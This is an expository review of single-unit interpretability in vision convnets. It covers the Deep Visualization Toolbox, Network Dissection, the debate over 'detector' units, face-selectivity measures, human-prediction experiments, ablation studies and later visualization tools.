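Bau and colleagues did this with a rotation. Suppose one unit responds only to wheels, with activation *w*, and another only to lamps, with activation *l*. Turning the two axes by 45 degrees gives the new values $(w + l)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(w - l)/\sqrt{2}$. The first now responds to both objects. No information is lost, because adding and subtracting the new values recovers *w* and *l*. A random rotation of conv5 does the same with 256 axes, so each new direction mixes all the units.

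After the rotation, conv5 of a scene-trained AlexNet had 80% fewer unique detectors (different concepts matched by at least one unit). Smaller rotations removed fewer detectors. The number also fell in ten repetitions on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, but by less, because that network had fewer detectors to begin with.

The rotated layer was about as useful for classification. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the researchers froze the convolutional layers of a scene network and retrained the layers above them. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without a rotation and to 51.7% with one. Training therefore produces units that line up with nameable things, even though the classifier could work about as well without that alignment.

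This is much stronger evidence than Szegedy and colleagues' rows of top images, and it suggests why those rows were misleading. For heads, the top images of one random mixture looked highly consistent, but across the whole dataset the mixture overlapped less with labelled heads than the best single unit did. A reader who saw only the top images could not have told the two apart.

However, the test only shows that single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. A well-chosen mixture might do better still.

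For each of 682 Broden concepts, Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, learned a weighted mixture of the units in a layer of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet to mark the pixels showing that concept. They compared each mixture with the best single unit on images not used to choose either. The mixtures scored higher on average in every layer, and up to four times as high for some colours.

A weighted mixture of units can always ignore all but one, so it should rarely do worse than a single unit, and a small gain would mean little. The number of units needed before the gain levels off is more informative. In conv5, marking the pixels of an object took about 16 units, and marking those of a part or material took about eight. Detecting whether a concept was anywhere in the image took up to 50 units for most kinds of concept. These numbers are close to the 30 to 40 units per class that Agrawal and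 colleagues found in 2014. Fong and Vedaldi also found that many units help to represent several concepts, which is hard to avoid when 256 units have to cover more than a thousand concepts.

Yosinski and colleagues were right that conv5 is more local than a random code, and "somewhat local" was a better description than "surprisingly local". A unit can be the best single indicator of a wheel even when other units hold most of what the layer encodes about wheels. Researchers have since broadened the term "unit". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses it for any single number computed from the input, including a weighted mixture of neurons.

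### The butterfly unit

The sharpest criticism of the detector claims comes from *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, by the psychologist Ella Gale and colleagues, mostly at the University of Bristol. They ran ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs through the AlexNet that comes with Caffe and kept the 721,536 it classified correctly. They calculated several measures of selectivity for 233 units in conv5, 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7.

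The main example is unit 1199 in fc6. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show monarch butterflies and one is a false alarm, so its precision is 59/60, or 0.98. That is well above 0.75, the 2014 standard for calling a unit a detector. But the collection contains 1,241 monarchs, and the other 1,182 activate the unit less than those top 60 images do. Its recall, the share of all monarchs above the threshold, is therefore 59/1,241, or about 5%.

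The two numbers pull against each other. If a user lowers the threshold to catch more monarchs, other images get through as well. Here are the main measures for this unit:

| Measure | What it compares | Unit 1199, for monarchs |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | monarchs among the top 60 images | 0.98 |
| Recall | monarchs in the top 60, out of all monarchs | 0.05 |
| Mean activation selectivity | (monarch average − average of the rest) / (their sum) | 0.92 |
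| Maximum informedness | recall minus the share of other images above the threshold, at the best threshold | 0.82 |
| False alarms at that threshold | images above it that aren't monarchs | over 99% |

The recall of 5% is about as high as this threshold allows, because 60 places can hold at most 60 of the 1,241 monarchs. A fairer measure is the share of a class's images that activate a unit more than any image outside the class does. A perfect detector would score 100%, but the highest score was 8%, for a monarch unit in fc7. Unit 1199's activation also varies widely among monarchs. It averages 39 and reaches 95, but 72 monarchs don't activate it at all.

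The figure of over 99% needs even more care, because it depends on how rare monarchs are. They make up one in 581 of the images. Suppose a threshold catches 92% of monarchs and 10% of everything else, for an informedness of 0.82. Those percentages come to 1,142 monarchs and about 72,000 other images, so 98% of the images above the threshold aren't monarchs. If half the images were monarchs, the same unit at the same threshold would be right 90% of the time. (The real figure is probably a little under 99%. With 72 monarchs at zero, recall can't exceed 94%, which limits the false alarms to about 98.7%.)

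Gale and colleagues have stronger evidence that the measures disagree with one another. Precision and mean activation selectivity had a correlation of only 0.38, and most of the other correlations were weaker. Unit 31 in fc7 has a selectivity of 0.94, nearly the maximum, but only 11 of the 100 images that activate it most come from its favoured class. Unit 0 in fc7 scores 0.81 for maypoles and almost the same for chainsaws, but orangutan is the most common class among its top images. A unit that is silent for most other images can have high averages for several classes at once, so a high score doesn't mean that the unit is specific to one class.

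They also tested units in newer networks that had met *Network Dissection*'s criterion for bus detectors, using 100,000 images of which 300 showed buses. The top-scoring unit in a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet had no buses among its top 100 images, while one of the best in a VGG-16 trained on scenes had 53. That falls short of the 2014 standard, but 100 random images would contain fewer than one bus on average, and the unit's average activation was ten times as high for buses as for other images.

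### What the criticism does and doesn't test

Gale and colleagues conclude that convnets of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, but their tests provide less evidence about the reports from the toolbox.

They scored every unit against ImageNet's classes, which include neither faces nor text. A perfect face unit would have low precision on this test, because its top images would be spread over the many classes that contain faces.

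Gale and colleagues also used different weights, those of Caffe's standard AlexNet rather than the network supplied with the toolbox, so none of their results apply directly to conv5_151. Among the conv5 units they tested, the highest precision for any ImageNet class was 0.77, measured on the top 100 images.

To test conv5_151, a researcher would have to run the toolbox's own network on photographs with corrected face labels, such as those of Yang and colleagues, and report precision and recall over a range of thresholds. To test text detection, they would first have to find the unit, then collect images with and without writing, including lookalikes such as fences and striped cloth.

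### What should "detector" require?

Gale and colleagues say the choice of standard is ultimately a matter of terminology, and they offer two. The strict one requires every member of the category to activate the unit more than any non-member does. The milder one requires an activation threshold that most images in the category exceed, with most of the images above it belonging to the category. They accept that someone might defend a lower standard, but not one that a unit with 8% recall could meet.

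*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a lower standard. The study examined the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene. Unit 150 scored 0.09 for airplanes in scene photographs. No training label named airplanes, though five scene categories, including runways and hangars, were related to aviation. On ImageNet, which was not used to train the network, a simple threshold on the unit's activation separated the two airplane classes from the other 998 with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplane images accepted and the share of other images rejected.

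The monarch unit does better by this measure, since its informedness of 0.82 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 91%, calculated as (1 + informedness)/2. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the airplane unit, because Gale and colleagues kept only images that the network had classified correctly and picked the best threshold for them. Even so, the two groups reach opposite conclusions about whether their unit is a detector from about the same evidence. If the airplane unit accepts 85.6% of airplanes and rejects 85.6% of other images, only about one in 85 of the ImageNet images above its threshold shows an airplane.

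Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the measure should account for how rare the object is. For someone watching a unit live, it should, because the chance that a lit tile means a face depends on how often faces are in view. The layers above can use a unit that isn't conclusive on its own. An activation that is nine times as likely with a monarch as without one is useful evidence, and a later unit can combine it with evidence from hundreds of others.

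The word "detector" suggests that a unit's activation determines whether something is present, which the measurements don't support for any hidden unit in AlexNet. All the measurements of unit 1199 fit a weaker description, that it responds more to monarch butterflies than to almost anything else. Removing selective units from a network tends to harm performance on the matching classes more than on others, but not in the pattern expected of true detectors.

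### Measuring selectivity for faces

Studies of face units mostly use measures from neuroscience, which compare responses to faces with responses to other pictures. These measures have the same problem. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, applied four of them to a VGG-16 network trained both to recognize faces and to categorize objects. One measure selects units that respond about twice as strongly to faces as to other things. Another, d-prime, divides the difference between the two average responses by how much the responses vary. The other two are statistical tests.

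When Lado and Dobs treated each position in an activation map separately, they classed up to 20% of positions as face-selective with the ratio measure and at most 3% with the other three. When they instead summarized each map as one number, as a toolbox user does when looking at a whole tile, d-prime gave the highest share of face-selective units, up to 35%. Averaging each map gave fewer face-selective units than taking its maximum.

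They also ranked units by how much face recognition worsened without them. The ratio measure came closest to that ranking, with a correlation of only 0.29 in magnitude. But when they chose 96 units by each measure and trained a simple classifier to tell 100 people apart, all four sets did about equally well. So a measure can identify units that carry information about faces but poorly predict which of them matter most. Unlike the toolbox's network, this one was trained on labelled faces, so the percentages don't show how many face units develop without labels.

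A statistical test can also find selective positions in an untrained network, and not only for faces. Baek and colleagues tested their untrained networks on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and found positions selective for 39 of them, including a flower called gazania.

### Face neurons in monkeys

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about "face neurons", cells in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys that respond more to faces than to other objects. Some of these cells also respond to clocks and fruit. In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) asked whether the cells respond to faces as a category or to shapes that faces happen to contain.

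Their method resembles the toolbox's way of optimizing images. A program showed a monkey synthetic pictures, measured how strongly one neuron fired, and used the results to produce pictures that made it fire more. The program couldn't compute a gradient for a brain, so it searched by trial and selection. The pictures it evolved made neurons fire about as much as real faces did, and sometimes more. One neuron fired 64 times a second above its background rate for the evolved pictures, compared with 26 for human faces and 18 for monkey faces.

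People shown the evolved pictures mostly didn't see faces. Asked for one word, they answered "monkey" for 14% of the pictures from face neurons and "face" for 4%. For pictures evolved from other neurons, the figures were 3% and 2%. People readily recognized real faces that the researchers had redrawn in the picture generator's style, so the generator doesn't explain the result. Bardon and colleagues conclude that face neurons are tuned to visual features that correlate with faces. The neurons were from monkeys, so the pictures might look more like faces to a monkey than to the human viewers.

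Vinken, Prince and colleagues, in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, reached a similar conclusion with ordinary pictures. They recorded how cells in and around the face areas of the macaque brain responded to hundreds of objects. A cell's responses to non-face objects predicted how selective it was for faces, which would be surprising if the cell only signalled whether a face was present.

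Context can matter as well as facial features. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports that face-selective cells in two macaques also responded to the place above a body where a face should be, even when another object was there. A toolbox user could test conv5_151 for the same effect by standing in front of the webcam with a hat over their face, since the unit's receptive field is large enough to include both head and shoulders.

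*Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a code based on visual features in the human amygdala and hippocampus, where neurons had been thought to represent a person regardless of appearance. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) describes a broader, continuing debate over whether the brain has special machinery for faces or handles all objects in the same way.

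*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (2026) adapts *Network Dissection*, a method developed for artificial networks, to describe the responses of human visual areas in words. The researchers trained networks to predict brain scans, then matched the predicted response of each small block of brain tissue against a dictionary of visual concepts.

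## Do these views let people predict and explain what a unit does?

Yosinski and colleagues write that the toolbox's views together give a better understanding of a unit than any single view. Their evidence is their own experience, such as the flowers that activated conv5_2 but didn't appear among its top images. Testing the claim requires a task with right and wrong answers. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines an explanation's usefulness as how much more often people correctly predict a model's behaviour with it than without it. Several groups have run such experiments with pictures like those in the toolbox, though mostly on other networks.

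### Can people name what the synthetic images show?

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Ella Gale and colleagues first used a program to make 100 synthetic images that strongly activate each unit and arrange them in one panel. Five or six paid volunteers looked at each panel, said whether the images had an object, an animal or a place in common, and, if so, named it.

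| AlexNet layer | Units rated | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Agreed name fits the top image's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 256 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| fc6 | 2,048 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| fc8 (output) | 995 | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

Only about 11 of the 256 conv5 units reached the 80% mark, far fewer than the toolbox reports suggest. However, the volunteers had learned from the training examples to answer "no" when the images shared only a colour, a shape or a texture, so a unit that detects stripes or fur counts as a failure. Raters who were free to name any theme in a unit's top images had accepted descriptions for about three quarters of the conv5 units in a scene-trained AlexNet.

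The images also came from a generator network published after the toolbox, so the percentages don't show how often people would recognize the toolbox's own pictures. Results for the output layer suggest that the images are part of the problem, because about 40% of output units didn't meet the criterion even though each one stands for a class with a known name.

People can also agree on what a panel shows and still be wrong about which photographs activate the unit. All the volunteers saw an object in the panel for unit 183 of conv5, and they called it "dogs". The unit's top photograph was a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

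### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, directly tested whether people could predict which images activate hidden units of GoogLeNet. On one side of the screen, a participant saw nine pictures that strongly activate a unit, and on the other, nine that activate it least. In the middle were two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range. The participant had to pick the one that strongly activates the unit, so guessing would be right half the time.

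Ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time when guided by synthetic pictures. With real photographs they reached 92%, answered about 3.7 seconds faster and felt more confident. Without pictures they were close to 50%. Both kinds of picture therefore contain information about hidden units, but photographs contain more. The synthetic pictures were made with a 2017 method, not the toolbox's.

A second experiment with 23 people varied the number of pictures. With a single strongly activating picture, participants were right 73% of the time for photographs and 64% for synthetic images. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating pictures, accuracy rose to 91% and 72%. This supports the toolbox's choice of nine pictures over one. It also suggests that the toolbox could usefully add images that leave a unit inactive, since it currently shows none.

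People who knew convnets did no better than people who didn't. Units that researchers had picked for their clear synthetic images were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones. This is mildly reassuring about hand-picked examples in publications, though an experiment this small could miss a modest difference.

A participant can succeed at this task without knowing what a unit responds to. Suppose a unit responds to feathers and its top images all show birds. Anyone who picks the photograph with a bird will be right, even if they believe the unit responds to beaks or blue sky.

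The weakly activating pictures also help participants choose the right answer. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating pictures with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Guessing would have given participants 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (a newer type of network). They could rule out one photograph because it resembled the weakly activating pictures. Using these scores as baselines reverses the ranking of the two networks. ResNet-50 scored higher in an earlier experiment, with 83% against 80% for ViT-B/32, but it gains only 23 points over its baseline, while ViT-B/32 gains about 27.

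That earlier experiment was much larger. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) collected judgments on 767 units in nine networks, with 30 people judging each unit. Accuracy with photographs was about 80%, and synthetic images helped less in every network where they were tested. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which dates from the same period as the toolbox.

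For two of the networks, the researchers then made the task slightly harder. They took the strongly activating test photograph from the 99th percentile and the weakly activating one from the 1st, rather than from the extremes. In a collection of 1.3 million photographs, about 13,000 activate a unit more strongly than the one at the 99th percentile does. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs and nearly to chance with synthetic images.

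Top images and synthetic images mostly help people predict a unit's most extreme responses. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the harder test was fair because each unit's activations fall off smoothly, without a separate peak for the strongest images. But a smooth distribution can still include responses to unrelated things. For example, the dog faces and flowers that activate conv5_2 could easily produce overlapping ranges of activation.

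### Do several views help more than one?

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues came closest to testing the toolbox claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They designed the task so that participants couldn't solve it just by matching similar scenes. They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch lowered the unit's activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy still activated the unit more strongly. Someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' eyes rather than whole dogs should be able to do this.

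Five groups of 50 people each saw different reference pictures:

- nine synthetic images
- nine top photographs
- a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic images
- nine photographs with everything blurred except the patch that mattered most to the unit
- no pictures

Pictures improved accuracy only slightly, from about 60% in the group without them to between 66% and 68% in the other four groups. The differences among those four groups, including the one shown a mixture of both kinds, were not significant. A rule that ignores the unit, such as choosing the copy whose main object is less covered, was right 63% of the time. Two of the researchers took the test and beat the recruited participants by only one to six points.

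This result neither supports nor refutes the claim that views work better together. The mixed group still saw only nine pictures, so synthetic images replaced some of the photographs, whereas the toolbox adds views without removing any. The difference between no pictures and the best pictures was also only eight points, which makes it hard to detect an advantage for any one kind of help.

None of these groups saw deconvnet views. The nearest substitute is the partly blurred photographs, which also single out the part of an image that drives the unit, and they gave no advantage. There are also broader doubts about such views. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, include Zeiler and Fergus's work among methods that highlight the important parts of an input. They cite experiments in which many of these methods produced almost the same picture after the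 experimenters replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. They don't say whether deconvnet was one of them, but Mahendran and Vedaldi's comparisons give a similar reason for caution about deconvnet itself.

More recent experiments show people several views at once. In each trial of their main study, Colin and colleagues displayed a synthetic image, nine top images and nine heatmaps of where the feature was active, much like the right side of the toolbox's window. Participants then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature, or described the feature in words. On a scale where 50 is chance, the typical clicking score was 86 for a vision transformer trained on labelled images and 71 for DINOv2, a similar network trained without labels.

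The study can't show whether the views complement one another, because every participant saw at least three. It tested features from a sparse autoencoder rather than raw units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

Participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 had the lowest score for clicking and the least agreement between descriptions. This is a reason to distrust people's sense that they understand a feature.

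Other recent work tests the toolbox's claim less directly. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the covered-patch task with newer synthetic images and a group that saw none, but only for output units, which correspond to named classes. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), four people and two AI models rated how clearly sets of synthetic images conveyed a common theme, but made no predictions. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes automatic scores for how clear a unit's example images are and checks the scores against human judgments.

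Participants in these experiments saw only stored pictures. They couldn't hold up an object, cover half of it and watch a unit respond, which is the main thing the toolbox adds. Live input might help people predict moderate activations, for which stored pictures are a poor guide. It might also just make people more confident without improving their predictions. To find out, an experimenter could give one group the stored pictures and another group the same pictures plus a camera, allow both equal time, and ask them to predict the unit's response to the same new photographs.

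### What happens when a unit is set to zero?

Predicting when a unit responds is different from knowing whether the network uses the response. Researchers study the latter through ablation, in which they set a unit's activation to zero at all positions of its map for every image and measure how much worse the network classifies.

Morcos and colleagues' *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compares the loss from removing a unit with the unit's class selectivity, meaning how much more strongly it responds to its top class than to the others. If selective units mattered most, removing them should cause the largest losses. In networks trained on the small CIFAR-10 images, the correlation was instead −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Early layers produced most of this effect, and later layers showed no relationship. According to *Analyzing biological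 and artificial neural networks* (2018), most units had little effect on accuracy. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units, or synthetic images for single units, may therefore be misleading.

This seems to conflict with *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018), which Gale and colleagues cite for the finding that removing selective units mainly harms performance on the matching classes.

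The two findings are compatible because one concerns overall accuracy and the other concerns particular classes, and a unit can be important for a few classes while having little effect on the average. Suppose that removing a unit lowers accuracy on one of 1,000 equally common classes from 60% to 30% and doesn't change accuracy on the others. Overall accuracy then falls by just 0.03 percentage points.

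Bau, Zhu and colleagues found a similar contrast in their 2020 study of a VGG-16 trained on scenes. They looked for the units in the last convolutional layer whose removal most harmed the recognition of ski resorts. Removing the top four of the 512 units lowered balanced accuracy for that class from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy over all 365 scene classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6% when those 20 units were removed. The top four units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, which one would expect to see at a ski resort.

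This is good evidence that a class can depend on a small group of units that people can name. But the researchers chose the units by how much damage removing them caused, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have picked them out from their pictures.

Ablation results can also be hard to interpret. If two units carry the same information, removing either one may do no harm, although removing both would. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), also by Leavitt and Morcos, describes a study with this pattern, in which removing units one at a time confirmed the 2018 result but removing many together suggested that selectivity was beneficial. Moreover, ablation can't show whether a network has to develop such units in the first place, because it damages a network that has already learned to work with them.

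Leavitt and Morcos changed how networks were trained by adding a term that rewards or penalizes class selectivity. The networks could perform well with little selectivity, and some performed better with less. Timing may matter, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important for learning in the first passes through the training data. These studies measure selectivity only for the classes a network learns to name, so they don't show whether the network uses its units that respond to faces or text.

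### From watching a unit to testing a hypothesis

Leavitt and Morcos think much research on single units stops too early. They cite the toolbox paper among many works that base claims on pictures or qualitative impressions. A striking picture can make people feel they understand a network whether or not the picture is accurate, and researchers may see what they expect to see. Leavitt and Morcos ask for falsifiable hypotheses.

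They illustrate this with increasingly strong statements. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" is too vague to test. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable but weak, because they might exist without contributing to the network's function. A stronger hypothesis predicts that removing a unit selective for curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, and that the loss will be larger for more selective units. It also includes a rival explanation, that the network relies on curve information spread over many units, and specifies which result would favour that explanation.

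This criticism applies when people treat a first impression as a finding, but the toolbox can still be useful as a source of hypotheses. Yosinski and colleagues presented their tools partly as a source of ideas for later research, and Leavitt and Morcos agree that a method can be valuable for suggesting a hypothesis that other methods then test. For example, the toolbox's users had the impression that conv5 is "surprisingly local", which was vague but concerned a question that other researchers could test by rotating the layer's axes.

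For example, saying that the face unit conv5_151 "detects faces" doesn't specify what evidence would count against that description. A better prediction is that covering the eyes and nose in a photograph will lower the unit's highest activation more than covering an equally large part of the shoulders. If the unit responds mainly to the outline of a head, this prediction should fail.

The experimenter would choose the photographs before seeing how the unit responds to them. Loading them from files would avoid webcam noise and let others repeat the test. The set would include people, cats and lions, as well as things that resemble faces, such as the fronts of cars. It would also include faces that activate the unit only moderately, because experiments with other networks show that the images that activate a unit most reveal little about those that activate it moderately.

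The patch on the shoulders is one control, because covering any part of a photograph might lower the activation. Another is to repeat the measurements on other conv5 units and on the same network with random weights. If covering the eyes lowers most units' activations by a similar proportion, the drop in conv5_151 is not specific to that unit.

The last test is ablation. The experimenter sets all 169 positions of the unit's map to zero and, within the same classes, compares the loss of accuracy on photographs with and without visible faces. Snorkels and harmonicas would be good classes to test, since blurring faces reduced accuracy on them more than on most. If the network uses the unit as a face detector, the loss should be larger for the photographs with faces. It should also be larger than the loss from removing a conv5 unit that is equally active but not selective for faces.

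The rival explanation, that face information is spread over many units, needs one more measurement. Let $\phi$ be the list of 256 conv5 activations at one position, and let $v$ be a weighted mixture of units, scaled to length one, that best separates faces from other things in a separate set of labelled photographs. The experimenter removes that mixture by replacing $\phi$ with

$$\phi' = \phi - \langle \phi, v \rangle\, v.$$

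If the mixture $v$ contains only unit 151, removing it is ordinary ablation. If removing the mixture does much more harm than removing the unit, the network relies mainly on face information outside conv5_151. The unit could then pass every test of its response to faces and still have little effect on the network's output.

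## How did inspecting single units become common practice, and how has it changed?

Yosinski and colleagues released the toolbox under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and change the code, and supplied a trained network and a four-minute video tour. In February 2024, Ecosyste.ms counted 3,975 stars and 931 forks on GitHub. A star is a bookmark and a fork is a user's own copy, so these counts measure interest better than regular use. Both counts seem to have stopped growing, since a later listing by Good First Issue gives 3,957 stars and 929 forks. The code last changed on 13 January 2020.

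Many later programs resemble the toolbox, but resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Optimized images, top images and deconvnet views are older than the toolbox, so a later program that shows them may draw on the same earlier papers. The evidence is much stronger where a developer reused the toolbox's code or named the toolbox as a model.

### Programs built on the toolbox

Arik Poznanski's *Deep Visualization Toolbox* extends the original code to handle branching networks such as ResNet and adds guided backpropagation. It also compiles its own copy of Caffe, so users don't have to do the hardest part of the installation themselves.

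The toolbox also has two views that summarize a whole dataset, one of which is a histogram of a single unit's activations over many images. If every value is zero, the unit is inactive and contributes nothing. In the live display, such a unit appears only as a dark tile, which could also mean that nothing in the room activates the unit.

The second view shows how strongly the activations of each pair of units in a layer correlate. Two units that always rise and fall together carry nearly the same information. Poznanski takes a layer full of strong correlations as a sign that adding parameters won't improve the network. But a fault in training could produce the same pattern, and a better-trained network might make good use of extra units.

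GitHub user jjennings955 wrote *visbox*, a similar program for Keras, another neural-network library, and calls it "heavily inspired by (and functionally inferior to)" the toolbox. It has about 500 lines of code and ran at 20 to 30 frames a second or more on graphics processors, but at 0.5 to 2 on an ordinary processor.

### Lectures and press coverage

The toolbox also reached people who never installed it. *Lecture 8* (2017), from KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, reproduces the page of the 2015 paper that describes the face unit, conv5_151. A note beside it reads, "Know this channel responds to human and animal faces." The note presents this as settled, although the paper based it on a few observations by eye.

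Li, Johnson and Yeung (2017) used a figure from the toolbox paper in *Lecture 11* at Stanford. Eight years later, Krishna (2025) showed the same figure in *Lecture 8* at the University of Washington, with a link to the video. Both sets of slides misdate the paper to 2014 and list 128 maps for conv5, although the toolbox's network has 256. The original AlexNet split conv5 between two processors, with 128 maps on each, which may explain the number. The shared mistakes suggest that one lecture borrowed from the other, and slides from Georgia Tech credit the Stanford course. Several universities may therefore teach the toolbox because one course included it.

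The magazine Nautilus printed a picture of the face unit next to a picture of the brain region that responds to faces. The comparison makes the unit seem better established than it was, since many studies since 1992 had confirmed the brain region's response. Yosinski told the magazine he wanted to understand networks "in the way we understand animals, or maybe even humans", by probing their parts and removing some to see how the others compensate.

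*Science* covered the subject in July 2017. Paige's *How AI detectives are cracking open the black box of deep learning* reports that the magazine based an explanatory video on the paper by Yosinski and Thomas Fuchs, who was then Paige's chief scientific officer. In the American Mathematical Society's *Shedding light on AI's black boxes* (2017), Susannah Shoemaker discussed the *Science* article but concentrated on a different approach, Rich Caruana's model of pneumonia risk. People can read that model's parts directly, so it needs no visualization tool, but Shoemaker notes that the approach is poorly suited to images.

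### From single units to groups

*Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) presents CNNVis, a program from Tsinghua University for people who design networks. Liu, Shi and colleagues cite the toolbox paper for its optimized images and object that grids of such pictures show neither what a unit does for different kinds of image nor how units interact. The toolbox's live camera, which they don't discuss, partly meets the first objection because a user can hold up different things, but it doesn't show how units interact.

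CNNVis groups similar layers, then groups similar units within a representative layer. Each group of units appears as a rectangle filled with image patches that show what the units respond to. The user can replace the patches with a table of each unit's average activation for each class. Curves between the rectangles show the connections, which the program bundles because a large network has millions of them.

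*Interactive Demo* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) describes how an expert used the program to improve a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The network had ten convolutional layers and an average error of 11.45%. A chart of how much the weights were changing showed an abnormal drop at the third group of layers. The expert opened that group and found that some units had zero activation for every class.

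If the input to a unit's rectifier is negative for every image, the slope is always zero and training cannot correct the unit's weights. A leaky rectifier outputs a small multiple of a negative input instead of zero, so the slope is no longer zero. For example, an input of −2 might become −0.3. The expert trained the network five times with each of eight multiples. Six multiples lowered the error, to 10.07% at best, and training failed with the other two.

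This is better evidence of practical value than most reports about inspection tools, because the expert changed the network and measured the result. But the leaky rectifier affected every unit, so the inactive units may not have caused all of the extra error. The expert could also have tried this known remedy without looking inside the network.

Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) brought similar methods to Facebook with *ActiVis*. They began designing it in April 2016 with more than 15 of the company's engineers, researchers and data scientists, and Facebook made it part of its machine-learning platform. They cite the toolbox as one of several tools for studying single inputs, and note that most visualization research concerned images. Facebook also needed to inspect models that processed text and tables of numbers.

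ActiVis shows a table in which each column is a unit and each row is either one input or a group of inputs that the user defines. In one example, a network sorts questions into six types but often mistakes questions about numbers for requests for a description. Many of the questions it gets wrong begin with "What is". The user can group all questions with that opening and compare the group's row with the others. The row has no clear pattern, which suggests that the network hasn't learned to separate the two kinds of question.

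Group averages save the user from looking at thousands of inputs one by one, but they can hide differences between units. For example, a unit that outputs 10 for one question in ten and 0 for the rest has the same average as a unit that outputs 1 for every question, even though the first may respond to something specific and the second may be useless.

Kahng and colleagues watched three Facebook employees use ActiVis for about an hour each. One of them found units that never activated and decided to change the training settings, but the study doesn't report whether this helped.

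### Cameras and classrooms

*Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) lists the toolbox among tools for non-experts, although Yosinski and colleagues also designed it for experts. A camera suits beginners because they can start without a dataset. Other developers also wrote programs for beginners.

*What Neural Networks See* (Kogan, 2017) let people explore the layers of a network with their own camera. The program is one of a collection of applications made with openFrameworks, a programming toolkit popular with artists. Parag Mital had used the same toolkit for ofxCaffe two years earlier. Kogan credits no earlier tool in the program's short description, so there is little reason to attribute the idea to the Deep Visualization Toolbox in particular.

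Wang, Turko and colleagues (2020), in *CNN Explainer*, name the toolbox as an earlier teaching tool that uses live webcam images. They interviewed four instructors and surveyed 19 people who had studied convnets. A common difficulty was connecting the arithmetic in one layer with the structure of the whole network. Clicking a unit in CNN Explainer starts an animation of its filters sliding over the layer below, and another click shows the multiplication and addition at one position.

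CNN Explainer runs in a web browser and needs no installation. It has 8,204 GitHub stars, according to awesome.facts.dev's listing for *deep-visualization-toolbox*, about twice as many as the toolbox. CNN Explainer is for teaching how a unit computes its activation, while the toolbox is for finding out what the unit responds to. Wang and colleagues observed 16 students using CNN Explainer. The students enjoyed it and felt it helped them, but a qualitative study like this can't show whether they learned more than they would have from a textbook.

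### Public catalogues of units

Google researchers made it possible to look up a unit without running any software. *Feature Visualization*, published in November 2017, includes optimized images for every channel of GoogLeNet, much as Yosinski and colleagues had published nine for every unit in their network. In announcing the paper, Google traced the work to DeepDream, its own program for making synthetic images, and to "lots of work by others since". That phrase may include Yosinski and colleagues' 2015 paper, but it is too vague to establish direct influence.

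A catalogue of this kind doesn't show whether the network uses a unit. Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which announced a follow-up article in 2018, acknowledges that the 2017 work left out how neurons connect to what the network does in practice. The follow-up combines optimized images with attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network contributed to an answer.

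A simple form of attribution estimates a unit's contribution to a class score by multiplying its activation by the slope of the score with respect to that activation. A unit with an activation of 20 and a slope of 0.01 has an estimated contribution of 0.2, while one with an activation of 3 and a slope of 0.5 has an estimated contribution of 1.5. The toolbox would show the first unit as a much brighter tile, although the second matters more to the class score. Like any estimate based on slopes, this one can be wrong when the activation changes by a large amount.

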